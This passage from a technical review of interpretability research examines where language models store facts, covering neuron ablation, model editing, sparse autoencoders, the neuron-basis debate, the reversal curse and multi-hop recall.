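Some neurons served several relations. The sets for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although the two relations also had many subjects in common. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation made the models worse at naming a landmark's continent, perhaps because both questions concern location. Sometimes switching off one relation's neurons *improved* answers about another, as we might expect if those neurons had been interfering.

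These experiments show that a fact is not necessarily stored in the neurons that, when switched off, make a model get it wrong. If the neurons for "CEO of" detect what a question is asking, switching them off can stop the model from naming a company's CEO even though the link between the company and the person is intact. More generally, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

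### Erasing a fact

Even an edit meant to remove a fact, with no new answer to drown out the old one, may leave the stored association in place. The edit can lower the old answer's probability by adding something that suppresses it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* illustrates the difference between suppression and removal with a language ability. Suppressing a single feature for French in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but the model could still understand it. The experiment changed activations, so it doesn't show that weight edits behave the same way.

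A similar concern applies to unlearning, training a model to lose particular knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows program, found that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### What a successful edit does show

A good edit still shows that the edited site can control the output. For the edit to hold across different phrasings, later layers must read what the edited MLP layer writes at the subject's name and use it as an attribute. The layer's activations must also distinguish the subject from similar ones, or the new answer would spread to them. ROME's formula guarantees neither condition, so its results on CounterFact are evidence about how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J work.

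Edits also work better at some sites than at others. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers, the model repeated the new answer without generalising properly. Middle MLP layers may work better because earlier heads have already combined the parts of the name, and many later heads can still read the result. An edit at layer 25 of GPT-J can change the answer to one prompt, but only the last few layers can carry the change to the end of the sentence.

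This explanation doesn't require the middle layers to hold the original fact, but it makes them a plausible place for it, because training also has to put an attribute where the model can identify the subject and later heads can read the result. The editing experiments therefore somewhat support the general claim that MLP layers store facts, but they can't show which layer holds the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

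## Neurons or combined directions as the units of storage

If MLP layers store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, we might hope to find it by reading their weights. *Fact Finding* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, was the most direct attempt. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They isolated the layers that do the lookup but largely failed to explain what happens inside them. Researchers have since disagreed about which units to study. Many look for directions that combine a large number of neurons, and some have recently gone back to single neurons.

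### Athletes and their sports

Nanda's team used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They chose people because unrelated people share parts of their names, so a model can't store the facts about Adam Smith in the embedding of "Adam" or "Smith". Each prompt started with an example about golf to indicate that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three.

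The team first worked backwards from the answer. At the last position, they replaced each component's output with its value for an athlete in another sport, only along the direct path to the unembedding. A few heads had large effects. One of them, L16H20, reads from the last token of the name, and the others depended heavily on it. Multiplying this head's OV matrix by the unembedding rows for the three sports gives a linear classifier built entirely from the model's weights.

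They then simplified the setup further by giving the model only the athlete's name and replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average.

| Version of the model | Sports identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole model, on athletes chosen because it knew them | 100% |
| Classifier in place of everything from layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Also with only the name as input and no attention from layer 2 | up to 94% |
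| The same, reading the result after MLP layer 6 | 85% |

In this reduced model, the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn them into a vector from which the classifier can identify the sport. For two-token names, the input to those five layers is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector.

This is better evidence for storage in MLP layers than the tracing experiments, because the layers still retrieve the facts with nearly everything else removed. But it covers only one kind of fact in one model, and the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons.

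### Inside the lookup

The neurons with the most direct influence on the predicted sport received inputs that already depended on the particular pairing of first and last name, so earlier neurons must have combined the names. The simplest alternative was that individual neurons each detect a combination such as "Michael" with "Jordan" and write the sport directly. If such a neuron read only the sum of the two name vectors, changing "Smith" to "Jordan" would raise the input to its nonlinear function by the same amount after "Michael" as after "Keith".

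The team's second hypothesis was *hash and lookup*. The first few MLP layers would turn each full name into an almost random vector, nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other names, and the later layers would map each of these vectors to a sport. The MLP that Garcia and colleagues constructed works this way. If Pythia worked this way too, probes should have been unable to read the sport until the hashing was finished, but they read it more and more accurately through layers 2 to 4. The team concluded that the strong version of the hypothesis was false. A weaker version might be true, but they found it very hard to test.

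They also couldn't trace the facts to specific neurons or to a single layer. The five layers weren't repeating the same work either, since cutting the connections between them broke the lookup. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the team essentially gave up on this part.

The team suspected that pure memorisation has no internal structure to interpret. When a network follows a general rule, it has to compute intermediate results, which researchers can look for. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett played baseball. Apart from weak hints, such as the likely origin of a name, the only meaningful quantities are the input name and the output sport. Over a fixed list of names, each neuron in between amounts to a table with one arbitrary number per name. They therefore suggested treating the early MLP layers like the embedding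 table, as a black box that supplies a vector for each name, and studying how later layers use that vector.

Garcia's MLP is a partial counterexample. Its first layer is random, so none of its neurons stands for anything, but we know what every entry in its last matrix is for because the matrix is a sum with one term per fact. Garcia and colleagues call this constructive interpretability, as opposed to mechanistic interpretability. A trained MLP could have an equally orderly structure that researchers wouldn't notice by looking for meaningful neurons. To find it, they would probably need the full list of keys and values, which they don't have for a language model.

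The team acknowledged another weakness in the negative result. With only 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons, many explanations would fit. But they did no better with toy models that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, even though they knew every item those models stored.

### Learned dictionaries

If meaningful directions don't line up with neurons, we can try to learn them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

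f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x′ = W_dec f + b

The list f is much longer than x, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term of the loss measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the vector. The second penalises feature activity, so most entries of f end up at zero. At the token "Jordan", an autoencoder might rewrite the stream vector as 3 units of "first name Michael", 4 units of "plays basketball" and a few dozen other features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

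Nanda's team doubted that this would have solved their problem, which was to find out how an MLP layer's weights map a name to a sport. Autoencoders describe the vectors before and after the layer, and the team already had a good idea of what those contained.

A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and is trained to match what the layer adds to the residual stream. One of its features could respond to Michael Jordan and write "basketball" to the stream, which would look very much like a stored fact. But this link is in the transcoder's own weights, and a transcoder can reproduce what a layer recalls without storing it the way the layer does.

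### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known use of transcoders for factual recall is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin" by reasoning, the model has to retrieve the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

The researchers replaced the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. They also fixed the attention weights at their values for this prompt. With both changes, the effect of one feature on another was linear, so they could draw an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are active features and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another.

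In the simplified graph, features for Dallas and for the idea of a state activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features related to capitals together raise the score of "Austin". A second path runs from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the model retrieves the state as a step toward finding the capital, because it changed Claude's own answer, not just the substitute's. It doesn't show which weights link Dallas to Texas. The method was also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and warned that some of what researchers saw might have been produced by their tools.

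### Problems with dictionaries

A dictionary never reproduces the activations exactly, and the part it misses has no labels. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for converting worse predictions into an equivalent loss of computing power. The missing part may matter more for factual recall than its average effect suggests, because a dictionary of limited size is likely to leave out features for rarely mentioned people.

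A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. In *absorption*, a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases. For example, a feature for basketball players might not activate on "Michael Jordan" because a separate Jordan feature already covers him. Anyone relying on the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Jordan as a basketball player.

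The features in a dictionary also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. In a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both versions. If a feature for Michael Jordan appears in one dictionary but not in another, we can't easily tell whether the model uses it as a unit.

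Perhaps the most serious problem is that autoencoders find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with models whose weights were random. The features from both scored about equally on automatic tests of interpretability. This is possible because the input is still real text, and a random network gives different vectors to different words. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to "basketball" and related tokens. So a feature that responds to a sport is poor evidence that the model has stored anything about who plays it. The California swap is much stronger evidence, because it changed the answer in the way one would expect from the feature's label.

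### The return to single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether researchers needed a dictionary at all. Earlier comparisons had often treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as the layer's units, but these entries are dimensions of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. When Arora's team used the neurons' activations instead, they found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that were about 100 times smaller.

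One study tested how many neurons a model needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". It estimated each neuron's contribution, kept the neurons that contributed most and set all the others to their average activations. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough for the model to prefer the right verb almost as strongly as before. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than the circuits made of neurons.

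The work on knowledge neurons showed that grammar is a weak test for factual recall, but Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey's team had found in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model give the capitals of other states. In most of 50 questions of this type, scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

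The match with the earlier graph is less striking because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand and knew what groups to expect. The neuron descriptions are still informative. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group is described as responding mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. If the descriptions are right, the model recognised Dallas by combining neurons with broader roles.

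Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) made a much more general case for neurons as the units of storage. A gated neuron can have strong negative as well as positive activations, so he counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and he attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

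On this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then extended to others connected to it. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. In the image model InceptionV1, where researchers first described superposition, he found that almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he applied later improvements in architecture, 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict arbitrary mixtures.

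As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some image models also fit this view poorly. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an early image network, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata might blame AlexNet's old architecture, but AlexNet isn't among the models he retrained.

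A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), quantified these claims in one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's expert activations to zero at every token raised its loss (its average prediction error) by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

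Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "sport" would separate basketball articles from most other passages. Telling basketball players from baseball players would be a harder test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also asked what texts the study had used, and whether its descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

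### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Some of the disagreement comes from looking at opposite ends of the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in layer 28 fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is polysemantic. Judged by its output, it has a single job, which is to promote the token "John". (It does this with negative activations, so it subtracts its output vector from the stream.)

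Since a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, Shone and Dunlap compare it, in the second part of their work, to a steering vector that the context switches on. To read this vector, they use the J-lens. If w is the neuron's output vector, J is the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final stream vector, and U is the unembedding matrix, then

token scores = U J w

For a neuron in a middle layer, using the lens accounts for what later layers usually do with its output, which multiplying w by U alone ignores. Researchers fit the lens separately to each model, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

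With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. So a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be at least partly readable.

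Anthropic calls the patterns that the J-lens reveals in Claude's activations the J-space. When its researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model could no longer reason through several steps but still recalled simple facts. We should therefore be careful about inferring from a neuron's J-lens reading that recall depends on the words it shows. Switching the neuron off is a more direct test of whether it matters for recall.

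In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) take a position between the two views. They accept that most neurons mix several concepts, but they split each neuron's weights into what they call vocabulary channels. Using only the weights and no text, their method looks for a direction close to the neuron's weight vector that strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. It then hides those tokens and searches again.

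Researchers tested 400 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. An AI model wrote texts to match each channel's description, and the researchers checked whether these texts activated the neuron more than others did. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for features taken from autoencoders and 17–25% for random ones.

These results can be consistent with those of Shone and Dunlap, because weights reflect everything a neuron could respond to or promote, including things that rarely matter in practice. To test how much they conflict, researchers could remove one channel at a time from a random sample of neurons and measure the change in the model's predictions on ordinary text. A neuron would have one job in practice if only its largest channel made a noticeable difference. If several did, a single label for the neuron would be misleading.

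### A smaller share but a larger number

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models. For each one, the study found the smallest share of neurons that the model had to keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
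|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons rose 36-fold.

The study also redid the neuron count for the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, plus all the neurons in a shared expert that is always on. Together, these made up about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

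Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are. The model sends similar tokens to the same expert, so each neuron there receives only a narrow range of inputs. In two other models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The study doesn't yet include this test for the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

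Both sides' numbers are compatible. The small share of neurons supports the claim that neurons are selective, but 286,000 neurons for one token is still far too many for a person to read. Arora's 200 neurons aren't a fair comparison, because they only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms, whereas the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions in general.

A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it sounds. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 nats, of which 1.7 comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. The avoidable part then rises from 0.3 to about 0.36 nats. If that part is inversely proportional to training computing power raised to the power 0.15, roughly as published scaling laws suggest, the pruned model predicts text about as well as one trained with a third of the computing power. Bushnaq applied the same kind of conversion to autoencoders,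 with the same uncertainty about the scaling curve.

Average loss is a particularly poor guide to whether a pruned model has kept its stored facts. On the same assumptions, the permitted rise is 0.058 nats per token. If forgetting an obscure fact raises the loss by 5 nats at the token where the answer appears, the model could forget such a fact once every 90 tokens and stay within the limit. Nobody in this exchange has measured how pruning affects facts of different rarity. A fairly easy test would be to ask a pruned model about well-known and obscure people and count how many neurons it needs for each group. If obscure facts disappeared first, the weak activations would play a large part in storage.

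### Overlap in the stream and among neurons

Cammarata's criticism of superposition is mainly about neurons and leaves open what happens in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects well-trained models near full capacity to pack extra features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not among their MLP neurons.

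One reason is that interference in both places would create too much noise. Another is that compression is much more necessary in the stream, which all the layers share. Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors, as the theoretical networks of Hänni and colleagues do, is probably not worthwhile. The last reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in MLP layers than there were neurons.

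The first three reasons are about what would be efficient, and both the capacity theorems and Elhage's toy models support the opposite conclusion in some settings. The VPD count is better evidence, although a method that looks for simple components might merge many rare facts into one component.

If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good units for studying MLP layers while learned dictionaries remain useful for the residual stream. Success with neurons in MLP layers would then not be evidence against using dictionaries in the residual stream, or vice versa.

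Researchers could test this by training a series of small language models on the same text, with the same residual stream width but fewer and fewer MLP neurons. If there is superposition among neurons, more and more unrelated inputs should share a neuron, and later weights should separate them by reading combinations of neurons. Cammarata's image experiments suggest that neurons will instead cover broader groups of related things. It would be important to check what later layers read, because Cammarata points out that in the original example from InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, nothing downstream read that combination back out.

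### More facts than neurons

The strongest reason to expect superposition among neurons is that models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but only 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda's team guessed that it stores more facts than that. Storing one fact per neuron would also leave most of the weights' capacity unused. Each neuron in GPT-3 has 12,288 input weights and 12,288 output weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, these weights could hold about 49,000 bits, enough to record which of 300 universities each of 6,000 people attended.

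But a neuron with a single function can still store many facts. Suppose a neuron's output vector promotes "basketball", and its input weights make it fire for several hundred players. "Basketball players" would describe it accurately, and Cammarata would presumably count it as clean. The input weights would store the facts as an arbitrary list of names. In 1965, Thomas Cover proved that a single threshold unit with d inputs can usually divide about 2d random points into two arbitrarily chosen groups. For Pythia 2.8B, with 2,560 stream dimensions, that is about 5,000 names.

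Real names are harder to sort because they share parts. If the input is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, no neuron can fire for both Michael Jordan and George Brett without also firing for Michael Brett or George Jordan, because the two pairs of inputs have the same sum. Earlier neurons have to combine the first name and surname. This may partly explain why Pythia's lookup takes several layers and many neurons.

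On this explanation, most neurons could have one describable job, as Cammarata claims, even if the lookup has no readable inner structure, as Nanda's team claims. A description of what a neuron promotes would be accurate but wouldn't include the names that make it fire. The explanation would also account for why changing one neuron seldom removes a fact, if several neurons with imperfect lists of names for the same sport together produce the right answer. However, nobody has shown that large models store most of their facts this way, and overlapping combinations of neurons could produce the same answers.

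Researchers could test whether neurons work as lists or facts are stored in arbitrary combinations of neurons by using models trained on invented biographies, because they know every person in the training data. In models that store many more facts than they have neurons, they could record every neuron's activation for every name, then remove neurons one at a time. If neurons work as lists, the names that activate a neuron should mostly share an attribute, and removing that neuron should weaken the attribute for those people. If facts are stored in arbitrary combinations, the names should have little in common, and removing one neuron should slightly weaken several unrelated facts.

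## What models can do with the facts they store

A neuron that fires for any of a list of basketball players lets a model get from Michael Jordan to basketball, but not from basketball to Michael Jordan. If models store most facts as one-way links like this, they should fail some questions that anyone who knew the facts could answer.

### From the answer back to the subject

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences gave the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others gave the description first. Each group had 30 facts in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered questions in new wordings:

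| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given the description and asked for the name, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither more training data nor a different model size helped. Yet models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so the problem is specific to recall from weights.

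The associative memory described earlier predicts this result. Let k be the key for Tom Cruise and v the value for his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The matrix W = v kᵀ stores the fact, and

W k = v

W v = (k · v) v ≈ 0

because k and v are nearly perpendicular. Getting from the mother to the son takes a different matrix, k vᵀ. This is just W with its rows and columns swapped, so in a sense W already contains the information, but the network never multiplies by the swapped version. Training adds the second link only if some text requires the model to predict "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which learning "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A but not the reverse.

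*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions. If the training data contains facts in only one direction, the part of the output-value matrix that would hold the reverse links is zero. The right answer then scores no higher than a wrong one, as in GPT-3. If a model instead stored facts purely as similarities between embeddings, as in the simplest form of Noroozizadeh's geometric memory, the links should work both ways, because a dot product is the same in either order.

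The evidence from real facts is less clear. When Berglund's team asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. Given the parent's name from these pairs, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't know GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Including only pairs that GPT-4 got right in one direction also exaggerates the difference. But the Llama 1 models, which had no safety training to avoid such questions, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

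Training can largely fix the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. But the models may simply be storing two facts instead of one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only when training explicitly requires the model to predict the original subject. Their probes suggested that even then, the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

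### Reversed questions in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The newest were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both since superseded. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives the right answer after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

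This gap is much smaller than GPT-3's, but the tests aren't comparable. Many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite order, so GPT-5 may have learned both directions separately.

On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder, and nine of the models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them. This doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question includes the subject of the stored fact among its options. If a model is asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and Tom Cruise is an option, it could look up each man's mother and pick the man whose mother is Pfeiffer, using only the link from son to mother. Reasoning could help in the same way, if the model lists possible answers and checks each one.

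### Two facts in one pass

A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother's name. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps inside Llama 2 models.

For the first step, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to read the stream at the end of the song's title. Stevie Wonder's score rose about 70% of the time. For the second step, they changed the stream slightly to increase that score and checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both steps succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

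These rates are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each test. The evidence also varied widely between combinations of facts, and was strong for some, such as finding a country from its anthem and then naming its president. Larger models did better on the first step but not the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest why the second step is harder. They studied Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They read a stream vector by inserting it into another prompt that led the model to describe what the vector represented. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, John Lennon first became readable at about layer 8 on average, at the "Imagine" position, and Yoko Ono at about layer 17, at the last position.

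If the link from Lennon to Ono is stored only in early layers, the model may identify Lennon too late to use it. By then the early layers have already run, and information can't move back down to them. To answer reliably in one pass, the model would need a second copy of the fact in its later layers.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took prompts where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They copied the vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and ran the remaining layers again. For 32–66% of these prompts, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

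This supports the explanation, but the percentages probably overstate how often it applies. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, and a case counted as a success if any one of them worked. Lennon and other intermediate answers also appeared later in the failed cases in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" because the country often appears near her name, without working out the year. Biran's team removed prompts that the model could complete with part of the question missing, which catches some shortcuts of this kind.

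The evidence for real two-step recall is better in newer models. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment with a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swaps took effect at earlier layers than direct swaps of the answer, so they probably didn't work by inserting the answer. At least some of the time, the model retrieves one fact and uses it to retrieve another, as in the Dallas example.

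Writing down the intermediate answer avoids the depth problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", his name enters the network again at the first layer, so every layer can look up facts about him. This is also why written steps need so much less capacity in Ravfogel and colleagues' theorems.

### Answers a model can rank but not produce

A model may contain information about a fact and still never give the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They measured how often different methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

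Some methods rated answers using only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Another used a linear probe of the model's activations as it read the question and answer. The probe scored 40% higher on average than the best of the other methods, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. For 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

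The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions and the output-based methods weren't, which may explain part of the gap. The probe is also given the proposed answer, so it tests recognition, as a multiple-choice question does. If a model has stored a link from an author to a book but not from the book to the author, including the author's name could help the probe without helping the model name the author.

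Calderon's team found a similar gap without looking inside the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. A fact counted as recalled if the model usually answered correctly in both directions and in two wordings. The gap was largest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most popular.

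Calderon and colleagues describe facts that a model has stored but can't recall as lost keys rather than empty shelves. If the model works as an associative memory, some of these facts may be stored under the wrong key. To test whether a fact is stored, they give the model about 100 words of the original article. The model could pass this test because it has memorised the passage, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did with biographies that were each worded only one way.

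### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Modern models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Surprisingly, this helps even with simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning nearly doubled this share in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of difficult facts. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones.

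To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another set of questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which it lowered accuracy.

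Filler gives the model more positions at which to process the question and retrieve facts. But it doesn't solve the Lennon problem, because a result from the top layers can return to the first layer only through words the model selects, and filler text is fixed in advance.

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman's team extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of the same length. For example, Gemini couldn't directly name the tenth king of Nepal but could after a list of the first nine. In the retrieval account, the other kings' names might supply extra keys linked to the answer, although the experiment didn't examine the model's activations.

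For a single attempt, filler provided most of the benefit. In another comparison by the same team, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets of questions, only slightly above filler. The recalled facts mattered more when the model had many attempts and only one needed to be right.

Recalling related facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of this difference. The gap was smaller, but still present, between attempts at the same question.

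Reasoning mostly recovers facts the model has already encoded. In Calderon's experiments, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded.

### Recognising a name

An associative memory returns an output for every key. If we multiply the matrix by the key for a person it stores no facts about, the output is all noise, but some candidate answer still gets the highest score. The model therefore needs another signal to determine when not to answer.

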